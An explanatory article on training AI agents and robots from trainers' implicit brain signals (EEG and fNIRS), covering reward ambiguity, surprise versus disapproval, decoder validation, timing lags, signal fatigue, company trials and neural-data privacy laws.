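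Comparisons between clips don't solve the problem, because adding a constant to every score changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount. Knox and colleagues studied the consequences in 1,080 training runs on 90 very small grids. In each run they learned scores from simulated preferences, then compared an agent that added up the scores with one that always picked the highest-scoring move. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether going round in a loop could gain points. The agent that added up the scores never finished when it could gain points from a loop and always finished when every loop lost points, whether or not finishing was the right thing to do.

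Knox and colleagues recommend adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with the agent sitting idle and earning nothing. This anchors the scores, because each comparison now includes steps that are worth exactly 0. In their tests, it moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0. A simpler solution is to always pick the move with the highest score and never add scores up, because adding the same constant to every move's score doesn't change which is highest. They point out that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT in effect do this already, since they treat every reply as a separate decision with a discount factor of 0. But an agent that doesn't look ahead loses VI-TAMER's ability to adapt when the grid's layout changes.

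Adding the same bonus for every move in a state also has no effect on COACH's basic update on average, because the bonuses cancel out. The bonus does affect E-COACH, which credits later judgements to earlier moves, so longer attempts collect more bonuses.

### What else to ask the trainer

The missing information is the value of each state, so the most direct remedy is to have the trainer evaluate situations as well as moves. The researchers could show still images of the agent in A and in B and ask how promising each one looks, or show complete attempts from different starting points. If they learned that A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 1, they could calculate the reward for every move:

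$$r(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + V^*(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$$

For going left from B, for example, this gives $-0.19 + 1 - 0.81 = 0$, which is correct. But the ratings of situations and moves have to be on the same scale, and a brain response to a still image may not be comparable with one to a robot's mistake. The answer to a rougher question, such as which of two situations the trainer would rather see the agent in, would at least rule out some rewards. It would distinguish the two trainers above, because the first values B more than A and the second values A more than B.

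A second option is to deliberately change the environment and collect new judgements. A single judgement of the new passage would distinguish the two trainers, because one would approve and the other would object. But no such experiment could distinguish two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, applied to every possible move with the same discount factor, because the same behaviour is optimal under both in every environment. This ambiguity is harmless if the only aim is for the agent to behave well.

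Demonstrations help in a more limited way. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that first estimate a reward from a person's demonstrations and then refine it with comparisons between clips. The demonstrations convey the overall goal, and the comparisons fill in the details. But a demonstration of the best route contains even less information than a full set of $A^*$ judgements, which also measure how bad every alternative is. Both trainers would demonstrate the same two moves to the right. Demonstrations are more useful for bringing the agent to situations it would never find by itself, where the trainer can then judge it.

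The researchers also need to find out how each trainer judges. Zhang and colleagues report that some people mostly reward good moves, others mostly punish bad ones, and some hardly respond at all. Instructions can also change what a trainer's silence means. In one experiment, researchers told trainers that the agent would take their silence as approval, or as disapproval, and the agent learned well only if it interpreted silence that way. Trainers can easily follow such an instruction when they press buttons, but they can't decide when to have an error response. The researchers would therefore have to measure when it occurs, for example by showing moves that are good but not the best, and moves that are poor but better than the agent's usual ones.

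## Is the brain reacting to what the trainer wants, or to something else?

A trainer's brain can respond to a move for reasons other than how well it serves their goal. The move may have been unexpected, the agent may have approached the right task in an odd way, or the trainer may have misread what happened. The decoder may also have learned to recognise something other than approval, because researchers usually choose its training labels without asking the trainer.

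### Surprise or disapproval?

Someone who expects an agent to do well will be surprised by its mistakes, so surprise and disapproval usually occur together. An unexpectedly good action causes surprise without disapproval, and psychologists have long disagreed about how the EEG response behaves in that case. The response may be a signed prediction error, which moves in opposite directions for outcomes that are better and worse than expected. If it is unsigned, it reflects only the size of the surprise, and an unexpectedly good action could produce the same response as a mistake.

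The dopamine theory predicts a signed response, and the dip that appears about 200 milliseconds after feedback is indeed usually deeper for losses than for wins. But some experiments have also found a deeper dip after unexpected good news. Talmi and colleagues found that the voltage was more negative when people missed out on money, which is bad news, than when they received it. It was also more negative when people escaped a painful shock, which is good news, than when they received one. A third theory is that the dip reflects only whether the news is good or bad, and that a later positive peak reflects how surprising it was.

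Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021), in *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, tested these theories with a task in which both wins and losses could be surprising. Lights moved around a circle, and 32 young adults pressed a button when they thought the lights would complete it. The software kept adjusting how precise they had to be, so that they won about 83% of the time in easy blocks and 18% in hard ones. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, these averages give roughly the following prediction errors:

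| Outcome | Expected score | Prediction error | Size of the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in an easy block | +0.65 | −1.65 | 1.65 |
| Loss in a hard block | −0.64 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Win in an easy block | +0.65 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
| Win in a hard block | −0.64 | +1.64 | 1.64 |

A signed response should differ most between a loss in an easy block and a win in a hard one, while an unsigned response should be about the same for both.

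When Hoy and colleagues analysed losses and wins separately, they found two overlapping responses. After a loss, a bigger surprise made the voltage at the front of the head more negative. After a win, it made the voltage more positive, mainly further back and more slowly. Added together, the two look like a single response that runs from bad to good, so analysing all the outcomes together seemed to support the signed theory. In that combined analysis, the signed error was the best predictor of the voltage at the front of the head 216 milliseconds after the feedback, and the size of the surprise mattered most about a tenth of a second later, further back on the scalp.

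The two brain responses each track only the size of a surprise, but they differ in direction, location and speed, so a decoder with enough electrodes could in principle tell a pleasant surprise from an unpleasant one. However, it has to learn the difference from examples. In a typical calibration session, most moves are correct and a few are mistakes, so every surprising move is also a bad one. A decoder trained on these examples can succeed by detecting surprise alone.

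The instructions given to the trainer may also matter. In experiments where people predicted how many points they would receive, the response looked signed when the instructions emphasised winning and losing, and unsigned when they emphasised accurate prediction. If the same is true of people watching an agent, asking them to judge whether each move is good would be better than asking them to look out for anything unexpected.

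Emotion also affects the signal. In *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, Heffner, Frömer and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG while people learned how a partner would behave. The early dip mostly varied with errors in predicting the reward. A later positive peak, a form of the P3, varied more consistently with the difference between the emotion people expected and the one they felt. A decoder that uses a full second of signal could pick up both, which matters because a trainer might be annoyed by a robot even when it is doing what they want.

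### What an agent learns from a penalty for surprise

Suppose the robot arm can again reach the cup by a direct route worth 0.81 or a detour worth 0.656. It takes the detour 90% of the time, and the trainer has come to expect this. The value of the starting position is then $0.9 \times 0.656 + 0.1 \times 0.81 \approx 0.671$, and the two kinds of feedback are as follows:

| Route | How often the arm takes it | Signed feedback | Penalty for surprise |
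|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10% | +0.139 | −0.139 |
| Detour | 90% | −0.015 | −0.015 |

Signed feedback teaches the arm to take the direct route, but a penalty for surprise teaches it to stick to the detour, because the penalty is nine times as large for the direct route.

More generally, if the arm takes the direct route with probability $p$ and the routes differ in value by $D$, the surprise is $(1-p)D$ for the direct route and $pD$ for the detour. The rarer route is always more surprising, whichever one is better. A penalty for surprise therefore strengthens whatever habit the agent already has. This is particularly harmful early in training, when the right moves are rare.

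The calculation assumes that trainers expect the agent to do what it usually does, but they may instead expect it to do what it should. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016), 19 people watched a cursor jump between the points of a grid with a target marked at one corner. The jumps were random, so the cursor's behaviour gave them no reason to expect the next one to go towards the target. Yet the size of a peak in their EEG about 180 milliseconds after each jump varied steadily with the angle between the jump and the direction of the target. The researchers suggest that people kept predicting the only appropriate move.

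If trainers generally expect the appropriate move, correct moves won't surprise them much, and penalising surprise will work almost as well as penalising mistakes. In a grid with a marked corner, the appropriate move is obvious. But a trainer won't expect an arm to reach through a gap they hadn't noticed, even if it is the right move. In the dog-training experiment, people did take the dog's earlier behaviour into account, although they gave their feedback deliberately.

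*Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency* found a barely significant difference between observers' brain signals after errors and after correct responses when the two were equally common. Rarity can't explain this difference, so it is weak evidence that observers respond to more than surprise.

Researchers could check their decoders by including surprising successes in the calibration session. An agent could fail four times out of five in one block and succeed four times out of five in another, much as Hoy and colleagues varied the difficulty of their task. If the decoder labels correct moves as errors more often in the block where the agent usually fails, it is partly detecting surprise.

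### The wrong goal or the wrong method?

A trainer can also be surprised by a robot that is pursuing the right goal. New Atlas' *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* gives the example of someone who asks a household robot for a drink and wants water. If the robot brings coffee, it has the wrong goal. If it fills a glass from the kitchen tap when there is a bottle of water nearby, it has the right goal but uses an unexpected method. An ordinary error decoder gives the same output in both cases, so the robot can't use it to determine whether to change its goal or its method.

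In September 2026, the South Korean university KAIST announced Neural Value Alignment, a system meant to tell these cases apart. Its researchers had developed the system with Microsoft Research Asia and published it online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* that August. They recorded EEG while people watched an AI perform tasks. According to KAIST, one pattern appeared when the AI pursued the wrong goal, another when it pursued the right goal in an unexpected way, and a third when the goal was wrong and the method unexpected. The researchers call the first response a reward prediction error and the second a state prediction error. They then trained a neural network to distinguish the responses.

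The agent keeps its goal and changes its method after a state prediction error, but after a reward prediction error it treats its goal as wrong and searches again for what the person wants.

This could speed up learning. Suppose the robot is considering four plans: water from the bottle, water from the tap, coffee from the pot and coffee from the machine. It starts to fetch coffee from the pot. A plain error signal rules out only that plan and leaves three. A reward prediction error rules out coffee altogether and leaves the two plans for water. A state prediction error leaves only coffee from the machine. But misclassifying a response now does more damage, because mistaking an objection to the pot for an objection to coffee would make the robot abandon the right goal.

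The evidence that agents adapt better comes from simulations. KAIST reports that the method adapted faster than existing approaches when a person's goal suddenly changed or some of the brain feedback was missing. An agent that used both signals did better than agents that used only one or relied on the person's observed behaviour. KAIST's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the decoder's accuracy, so it is hard to judge how well the system would work with a live trainer. New Atlas notes that no freely operating robot has yet corrected itself by continuously reading someone's EEG.

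The categories themselves are hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, a reward prediction error means that prospects have become better or worse than expected, for whatever reason. Suppose water is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot could hand over the bottle on its third move or a glass of tap water on its seventh. The bottle plan is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the tap plan $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. If the robot turns towards the kitchen, someone who expected the bottle should have a reward prediction error of about −0.28, even though the robot has the right goal. Someone who expects water and sees coffee has seen both an unexpected event and a bad outcome. An experiment can use tasks that separate the two kinds of error, but in a real kitchen they will often occur together.

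A state prediction error is also unsigned. If the robot finds a cold bottle on a shelf the person had forgotten about, its method is unexpected but better than the one the person had in mind. Under the rule KAIST describes, the robot would treat the person's brain response as a sign that its method was wrong. To avoid this, the decoder would also have to detect whether the surprise was pleasant, which brings back the dispute over signed and unsigned responses.

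### What did the decoder learn to recognise?

The labels in the Tufts experiments came from near-optimal policies, not from the participants, so Santaniello and colleagues suggest finding ways to capture users' preferences more directly. The problem also arises outside fNIRS research. Zander and colleagues, for example, labelled the cursor's jumps by their angle to the target.

The research can be circular when researchers use a policy that already performs the task well to decide which actions are good. They train the decoder to reproduce those decisions from brain recordings, train the agent on the decoder's output, and then measure the agent's success on the same task. If the agent improves, the recordings probably contained some information about the right actions, but the researchers already knew what those were. The experiment doesn't show whether the method could discover a preference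 they had not anticipated.

The labels also distort the decoder's measured accuracy. Suppose the trainer disagrees with the labels on a share $d$ of moves, and the decoder reads the trainer's judgement correctly with probability $a$. If its mistakes are unrelated to the disagreements, it will match the labels with probability

$$a(1-d) + (1-a)d$$

If a trainer disagrees with one in ten of the labels used to test a decoder, a decoder that reads the trainer's opinion perfectly would score 90%. Another decoder might respond only to the brain's reaction to a falling block, and it could score 100% if every bad move in the test involved a falling block. Researchers who compared the two by accuracy would wrongly choose the one that ignores the trainer's opinion.

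An fMRI result shows that how well an optimal policy's choices can be decoded from a person's brain activity can depend on how closely that person behaves like the policy. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) used recordings of people learning which option was usually rewarded, while the correct option changed from time to time. For each of 84 participants, the researchers calculated what an optimal policy would have chosen given the same history, then tried to decode those choices from prefrontal activity related to prediction errors. Balanced accuracy was 63% for the participants who behaved most like the optimal policy and 52.5%, barely better than guessing, for the others.

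These people were making choices themselves, so the result may not apply to someone who watches an agent. Those with low scores may also have been inattentive or confused, rather than pursuing a different goal. A researcher who sees only low decoding accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, and might mistake a trainer's unusual preferences for a noisy signal. Dropping participants for low accuracy might then exclude the people whose preferences the agent most needs to learn.

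Researchers can reasonably defend such labels as a convenient way to calibrate a decoder, since nearly everyone dislikes seeing a robot make mistakes like throwing a block across the room. If people's brains respond in much the same way when a robot violates their personal taste, the decoder could then detect tastes that nobody had labelled. Iturrate and colleagues' robot arms succeeded with new targets, which offers some support for this. But the researchers assigned those targets to the volunteers, who had no reason to prefer one position over another.

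One way to test the defence is to compare the decoder's output with what people report. Zander and colleagues have some of the necessary data. Throughout their experiment, participants pressed one key if they found a jump acceptable and another if they didn't. The software logged these answers but didn't use them to guide the cursor. The most informative jumps would be those where the person's answer differed from what the angle would predict. If the decoder's output matched the person's answer on those jumps, that would be evidence that it detects the person's judgement rather than the angle of the jump.

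People make mistakes when they report whether they approve of a move, and preparing to press a key produces brain activity that a decoder could pick up. Asking about every move also gives up much of the convenience of implicit feedback. Researchers could instead pause after a random tenth of the moves and ask whether the trainer approved. They would need to do this only during calibration and occasional checks.

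A stronger test would compare people with opposite tastes. Suppose some participants like a robot arm to be fast and others like it to be careful. The researchers calibrate each person's decoder on dropped blocks, which both groups dislike, then show everyone the same clips of a fast arm and a careful one. Suppose also that the decoder flags 70% of the actions people dislike and 30% of those they like. If it is detecting disapproval, it should flag the fast arm 70% of the time in the group that prefers careful movement and 30% of the time in the other. If it responds only to speed, surprise or something else in the scene, the rates should be about the same in both groups.

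*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a way to check whether the gain from combining EEG with other inputs comes from the EEG that belongs to each sample. The EEG recordings are swapped between samples at random, and everything else is left unchanged. If the prediction is just as good afterwards, the gain did not depend on the matching recording. With trainers of opposite tastes, researchers could swap recordings between two people who had watched the same clip. If the decoder still predicted what each of them liked equally well, it would be reading a response they have in common.

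### When the trainer is mistaken

A trainer reacts to what they believe is happening, so if they can't see everything that matters, their judgement can be wrong even when it is decoded perfectly. Suppose a cable lies across the direct route to the cup and would snag the arm, which would then earn no reward. The arm's camera shows the cable, so the arm takes the detour. The trainer can't see the cable and is 90% sure the direct route is clear.

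A trainer who judges a move by its value will average over the situations $s$ that they consider possible, giving each one the probability $b(s)$ that they assign to it:

$$\hat{Q}(a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

To this trainer, the direct route seems worth $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, compared with 0.656 for the detour. They will therefore disapprove of the detour, although it is the only route that works. Repeating the move won't help, because the trainer has the same false belief each time, and neither will adding trainers who all watch from the same side of the table. Either the arm has to show them the cable, for example by displaying its camera view, or the software has to keep track of what they could see and give less weight to judgements that depend on what they couldn't.

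The trainer's beliefs about the agent's ability also matter, because a prediction error depends on what the person expected. In a follow-up experiment, Hoy and colleagues asked people to rate their chances, and the ratings were too pessimistic in the easy condition and too optimistic in the hard one. The main EEG results still held when the researchers added similar biases to their model. But for an individual trainer, such a bias can change the strength of the feedback a lot. If a robot succeeds 18% of the time and the trainer knows this, a failure produces an error of −0.36 on the scale in the table above. If the trainer thinks it succeeds 30% of the time, the error is −0.6. An agent that took the size of the response as a measure of how bad the action was would wrongly treat the same action as worse in the second case.

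### Would the trainer still object on reflection?

A trainer can also understand what happened and dislike it, then decide a moment later that it was right. Someone who wants to improve their posture may be irritated every time a robot reminds them to sit up. If the robot learns from that irritation, it will stop reminding them.

IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, says current methods for aligning AI systems with human values focus on revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. A person choosing between two chatbot answers at least has time to think, but Zander and colleagues' decoder used only brain signals from the first 450 milliseconds after each cursor jump.

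They see this speed as an advantage. A conscious judgement can involve slow, effortful steps, such as weighing one interpretation against another, and the person then has to turn it into a command. Reading the brain's first response avoids all this. But weighing interpretations is also how people correct a hasty reaction. Zander and colleagues imagine an electronic book that rewrites itself according to what the reader seems to enjoy, possibly without the reader knowing. A reader may hate the death of a favourite character and later decide that it was the best part of the book. Software that responded to the first reaction would have kept the character alive, and the reader could not have changed their mind.

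A person's considered view can also be wrong. People may say that they don't mind how close a robot stands and still tense up whenever it approaches. They may be polite, or they may not have noticed their own discomfort. When the first reaction and the considered view disagree, researchers can use the disagreement to choose which moves to ask about. They could replay those moves after the session, explain what the agent was doing, and let the trainer confirm or withdraw the objection.

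Quick reactions can still reveal a goal that the trainer holds steadily, as the rest of Zander and colleagues' experiment shows. After 600 random jumps to calibrate the decoder, 16 participants went on to a live version. If the decoder classified a jump as correct, the cursor became more likely to move in that direction again. The researchers compared it with a cursor that moved at random and with a simulated one that received perfect feedback:

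| Grid | Jumps to reach the target: random | With brain feedback | With perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

Brain feedback closed 82% of the gap between random and perfect feedback on the small grid and 88% on the large one, although the decoder had no training data from the large grid. The participants didn't know that they were influencing the cursor, but they were deliberately judging every jump, because they had to press a key to say whether it was acceptable. The experiment shows that people can guide a device without knowing it, but it doesn't show that the device could have learned as much from people who weren't trying to judge its movements.

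The cursor could learn so quickly because the target was always in one of four corners, and the software only had to work out which direction the person favoured. Suppose all four corners are equally likely at first, and a jump to the southwest gets a "correct" label 80% of the time if that corner is the target and 20% of the time if it isn't. After one such label, the probability that the southwest corner is the target rises from 25% to 57%. After two it is 84%, and after three about 96%. Scattered misreadings and passing reactions soon stop mattering, because they don't consistently favour any one corner.

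The trainer can also check an inferred goal much more easily than the reactions behind it. Reviewing 120 separate responses to a cursor would be tedious, but the trainer could answer one question about whether they wanted it to go to the southwest corner. For a household robot, the question might be whether the person really wants it to stop reminding them about their posture.

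## What makes the method hard to use outside the laboratory?

*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 studies in which error responses helped a person and a robot work together. All of them took place in laboratories. In most, the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes at random in 20–35% of trials. A robot at work should make mistakes far less often, and when errors are rare, most of a decoder's alarms are false.

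A system may also perform well in the laboratory with little help from the brain signal. In one of the 13 studies, a robot chose targets to drill. When the brain decoder detected an error response, a human supervisor could correct the choice with a hand gesture, which the software read from muscle activity. The robot reached the right target 97.3% of the time. But the decoder was right only about 54% of the time, in a test with two people, so the gestures probably contributed more than the brain signal.

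### When did the action happen?

An EEG decoder's window has to start at the right time, which is harder to determine with a smoothly moving arm than with a cursor that jumps between squares. In people watching a cursor, the peaks in the EEG signal came only 60 to 70 milliseconds apart, so a window that starts 70 milliseconds late has an upward peak where a downward one should be. A trainer watching an arm may need several tenths of a second to see where it is heading.

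The usual remedy is to make the agent move in separate steps with a pause after each, which slows it down and rules out many real tasks. Another is to wait for an event with a clear time. Some of the experiments that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tabulate start the window at a collision or at the end of a movement. The agent then gets no feedback on the approach that led to the collision.

The software can run the decoder continuously to look for an error response at any moment, but this gives it many more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it checks five windows a second and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a two-second movement would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Overlapping windows share much of their signal, so the true figure would be lower, but the programmer would still have to set a stricter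 threshold, which would make the decoder miss more real errors.

### Which action caused the reaction?

With fNIRS, the exact start of the action matters less, but the brain's response lags by 5 to 7 seconds. In that time, an agent that moves every 1.5 seconds, as in several of the EEG experiments, makes three or four more moves, and a robotic arm that takes ten commands a second receives 50 to 70 more commands. Working out which action the trainer disliked is an example of the credit assignment problem, which is deciding which past actions deserve credit or blame for a result.

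Santaniello and colleagues labelled each window of signal by its last moment, even though the blood response to that moment had barely begun. This could work because each scripted failure lasted until the end of the attempt, so an agent that had been doing badly six seconds earlier was usually still doing badly.

The same approach would fail with shorter mistakes. Suppose the signal perfectly reflects what the agent was doing six seconds earlier. If good and bad stretches alternate every 20 seconds, the label is wrong for the first six seconds of each stretch, or 30% of the time. If a bad stretch lasts only three seconds, all of the disapproval is assigned to the good moves that came after it.

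The simplest way to correct for the lag is to pair each brain reading with whatever the agent was doing six seconds earlier. But the lag varies by about two seconds, so a reading could still correspond to any of one or two actions if the agent moves every 1.5 seconds, or about 20 if it takes ten commands a second.

An eligibility trace divides the blame among several moves. It is a running record of recent actions that fades with time. In an algorithm such as COACH, which adjusts the policy's numbers $\theta$ in proportion to the feedback $f_t$, the trace $e_t$ replaces the term for the latest action:

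$$e_t = \lambda e_{t-1} + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta f_t e_t$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the record fades. The latest move has a weight of 1, the one before it $\lambda$, and a move $k$ steps back $\lambda^k$. This weighting suits a trainer who reacts quickly. With a six-second lag and a move every 1.5 seconds, the move that caused the reaction is four steps back. At $\lambda = 0.8$, that move has a weight of 0.41 and the weights of all the moves add up to 5. It therefore gets about 8% of the blame, which is the largest share any value of $\lambda$ can give it.

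A trace for fNIRS should therefore peak at the lag and not at the present:

$$e_t = \sum_k w_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-k}|s_{t-k})$$

For example, the weights could be 0.5 for the move four steps back, 0.25 for each of the moves on either side of it, and 0 for the rest. The mistaken move then gets half of the blame, and the moves next to it get the other half. This misplaced blame tends to even out over many attempts if the agent varies what it does before and after a mistake. But if two moves always occur together, such as lowering the hand and closing the gripper, no amount of data will show which one the trainer disapproved of.

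Weighting also cannot recover detail that the recording has lost. Santaniello and colleagues filtered their signal to remove anything that repeats faster than once every five seconds. If an agent alternates between a good move and a bad one every 1.5 seconds, the pattern repeats every three seconds, so the filter removes it. The Tufts researchers suggest using fNIRS with EEG, which could mark the moment of a mistake while the blood response helps confirm it.

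### The response changes

Using a decoder days after it was fitted means assuming that the trainer's brain still responds in the same way. *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* (Liu, Iwane and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Texas at Austin study that followed 32 people over five days of training. The participants steered a cursor towards a target with one thumb, and in half of the trials the software bent the cursor's path by 3, 6, 9 or 12 degrees. One group pressed a button to report whether they had noticed a bend, and then learned whether they were right. The other group saw whether a decoder's classification of their EEG matched what had happened.

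The late positive peak after 6-degree bends grew from about 0.9 microvolts on the first day to 1.5 on the last. It grew in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so practice seems to have been enough without feedback from the brain signal.

People also got better at noticing the bends, but this explains only a small part of the growth in the brain response. In the button group, the peak averaged 1.46 microvolts for 6-degree bends that people noticed and 0.43 for those they missed. Their detection rate rose from 69% to 77%, which by itself would add about 0.08 microvolts to the average peak, but the average rose by 0.61. The response to noticed errors probably grew too. However, these people were steering the cursor themselves, and a trainer who only watches may not change in the same way.

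Boredom and mental effort can also weaken the brain's response to errors. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which people helped a robot explore a large virtual maze and saw it take a wrong direction in 30% of trials. Some participants were bored by the second half, and their error responses shrank. In another experiment, people steered a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and their responses to the arm stopping unexpectedly were weaker when the sums were harder. Giving a bored trainer a second task could therefore weaken the response further.

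When the error response shrinks, the agent needs more labels to judge each move. Suppose a decoder catches 80% of errors and passes 80% of correct moves. If the error response shrinks by a third while the background noise stays the same and follows a bell curve, the decoder will catch only 61% of errors, and the agent will need about nine labels per move, up from four. With the best new threshold, the decoder classifies about 71% of both kinds of move correctly, but the agent still needs about nine labels because the signal is weaker. If the response grows, as it did in Texas, recalibrating lets the agent benefit more from the clearer signal.

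Short sessions and frequent breaks are the obvious way to limit fatigue and boredom. Researchers can also check whether the signal has changed by having the agent make deliberate mistakes and counting how many the decoder detects. With 30 such mistakes, a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 61% would be about two and a half times the standard error, enough to suspect that the signal has changed. If one move in five is a deliberate mistake and the agent moves every 1.5 seconds, the check takes just under four minutes. It is safe in a simulation, but few people would want to run it on a real robot that could drop things.

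### Movement and set-up

Blinks, eye movements and tense muscles produce voltages many times larger than an error response of one or two microvolts. Someone working alongside a robot in a workshop can't stay as still as the Texas participants, who moved only a thumb during trials and had to avoid blinking. Each of their visits also began with 90 seconds of deliberate blinking and eye-rolling, recorded with three extra electrodes near the eyes.

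Artefacts are worst when they coincide with errors. If a trainer always glances at a dropped block, the glance follows the mistake as reliably as the brain response does, and a decoder may learn to detect the glance instead. The agent might still learn from it, but a cheap camera could detect the glance without electrodes. Researchers can test whether the brain recording adds anything by checking whether a second decoder, trained on the eye and muscle signals alone, does just as well.

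Achanccaray and colleagues consider wireless EEG necessary for real workplaces, with the device firmly attached so that it does not interfere with the work. Wireless EEG removes the cables but not the interference from muscle activity. fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG. The Tufts team used an fNIRS probe designed to suppress the effects of motion and of blood flow in the scalp, but they still list motion artefacts among the limitations of fNIRS.

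Preparation also takes up much of the time. A visit for the Texas button group lasted about 90 minutes and contained 320 trials. The cursor took about 1.6 seconds to reach the target, so participants watched it move for roughly eight and a half minutes per visit. The rest of the time presumably went on preparing the electrodes, recording eye movements, giving answers and taking breaks.

Each new person usually needs 20 to 30 minutes of calibration, which gives the agent no feedback. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues call for systems that skip long calibration and adapt to changes. Generic decoders and short fine-tuning sessions shorten calibration but usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Santaniello and colleagues instead recorded data once and reused it to train their robot arm. They present this as practical where a live set-up isn't, but the trainer can then judge only the behaviour in the recordings.

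### How much is a noisy label worth?

Information theory offers a way to compare brain labels with button presses. One bit is the amount of information in a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If good and bad moves are equally common, and a label is right with probability $a$ for both, it carries

$$I = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits. A label that is always right carries 1 bit, and a coin toss carries none. In between, the information falls much faster than the accuracy:

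| Accuracy of the label | Bits per label | Labels needed to match one press at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.71 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 6 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 25 |

The 95% figure for button presses is an assumption. It is reasonable for an attentive person who can see the task clearly, but the online workers who judged a moving agent in Xu and colleagues' test may have done much worse. The comparison also assumes that the decoder's errors occur at random.

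Both kinds of label become less useful as the agent improves, because the trainer has less to tell it. When only one move in twenty is wrong, a press that is 95% accurate carries about 0.17 bits of information and a brain label that is 80% accurate carries about 0.06, so it takes nearly three brain labels to match one press.

The brain signal adds little if the trainer can press a button for every move. It is more useful when the trainer would press only occasionally, because it can still label every move. With a move every 1.5 seconds, the signal gives 40 labels a minute, which at 80% accuracy provide about 11 bits of information. A trainer who presses a button on one move in five, chosen at random, provides about 5.7 bits a minute.

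The button also needs no calibration, so it can provide feedback from the start. If calibrating the decoder takes 25 minutes, the brain signal catches up in total information after about 51 minutes, even if fitting the electrodes takes no time. At 70% accuracy, the brain signal provides about 4.7 bits a minute and never catches up. Saving the button for the moves that matter most would increase its advantage.

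Labels from brain signals take no effort to give but are noisy, so they make most sense when the person would be watching anyway, wears the sensors for some other reason, or can't press a button, such as while demonstrating a task with both hands. They make much less sense if a healthy volunteer has to travel to a laboratory and put on a cap just to avoid pressing a key.

### Companies have begun to record workers

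Encord, an American company that started out making tools for labelling images, is testing brain recording on people whose hands are busy. According to Dir.bg's *Могат ли мозъчните вълни да направят роботите по-умни?*, employees at its warehouse in San Leandro, California, play Jenga and perform other tasks while wearing glasses with a camera and sensors that record their brain waves. Encord developed the system with Zander Labs, a German start-up. The brain data is supposed to improve the recordings robots learn from by showing when a person hesitates, makes a mistake or acts with confidence.

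This trial uses the brain signal to label the person's own movements rather than a robot's, which avoids some of the difficulties. People know what they meant to do, and a falling Jenga tower clearly marks the moment of failure. But the player has to reach and lean, which interferes with EEG recording, and hesitation over a block may show only that the block is hard to move.

Encord's head of robot learning says that the data robots need doesn't exist yet. The company says its annotated recordings are up to 100 times as valuable for training as ordinary first-person video and cost about 20 times as much. Even if both figures are right, they don't show what the brain signal adds, because the recordings also come with detailed written descriptions of each action. A fair test would be to train one robot on the complete data and another on the same data without the brain signal. Dir.bg reports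 no such comparison.

Zander Labs says that leading research institutes across Europe already use its platform. BrainCo, a brain-computer interface company founded in 2015, combines EEG with human demonstrations and data from robots. eWeek's *BrainCo Unveils EEG Platform That Lets Users Control Robots With Brain Signals* reports that the company believes this could teach robots why people do things as well as what they do. Neither company's statement includes a measured gain in a robot's learning.

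### What else does a recording reveal?

A trainer who presses a key chooses what feedback to give, but a brain recording also contains whatever else the sensors picked up. Because error responses shrink with boredom and mental workload, an employer who collects them to train a robot could also try to identify bored or overloaded workers. Others might want the recordings too. The United Nations warned in an October 2026 report that signals from a gaming headset could one day be used as evidence in court, according to dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026).

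Consent is difficult because trainers can agree to wear the sensors but can't choose their reactions, and they may not know what later software could infer from the recordings. The Texas participants gave written consent to an experiment that an ethics commission had approved. A company that records its staff may not face the same review, and its employees may find it hard to refuse.

Laws on neural data differ from place to place. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, but Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) lists Vermont as the fifth state to classify neural data as sensitive, after California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana. Vermont's law, S.71, requires consent and limits the purposes for which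 companies may use the data. When Pluribus News published *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026), Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but the governor had not yet signed it.

The details decide whether these laws would protect a trainer:

- **California.** Testimony on the Vermont legislature's website, Collins (2026), in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, records that SB 1223 made neural data "sensitive personal information" in September 2024, without a single vote against it. The law covers employees' data as well as consumers', according to Mathews (2025), in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*, but only at businesses above certain thresholds.
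- **Colorado.** HB 24-1058 took effect in August 2024. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that companies need express consent to collect or use neural data. But Mathews points out that the law covers only data used, or intended for use, to identify someone. A company that used EEG purely to judge a robot's moves might fall outside it.
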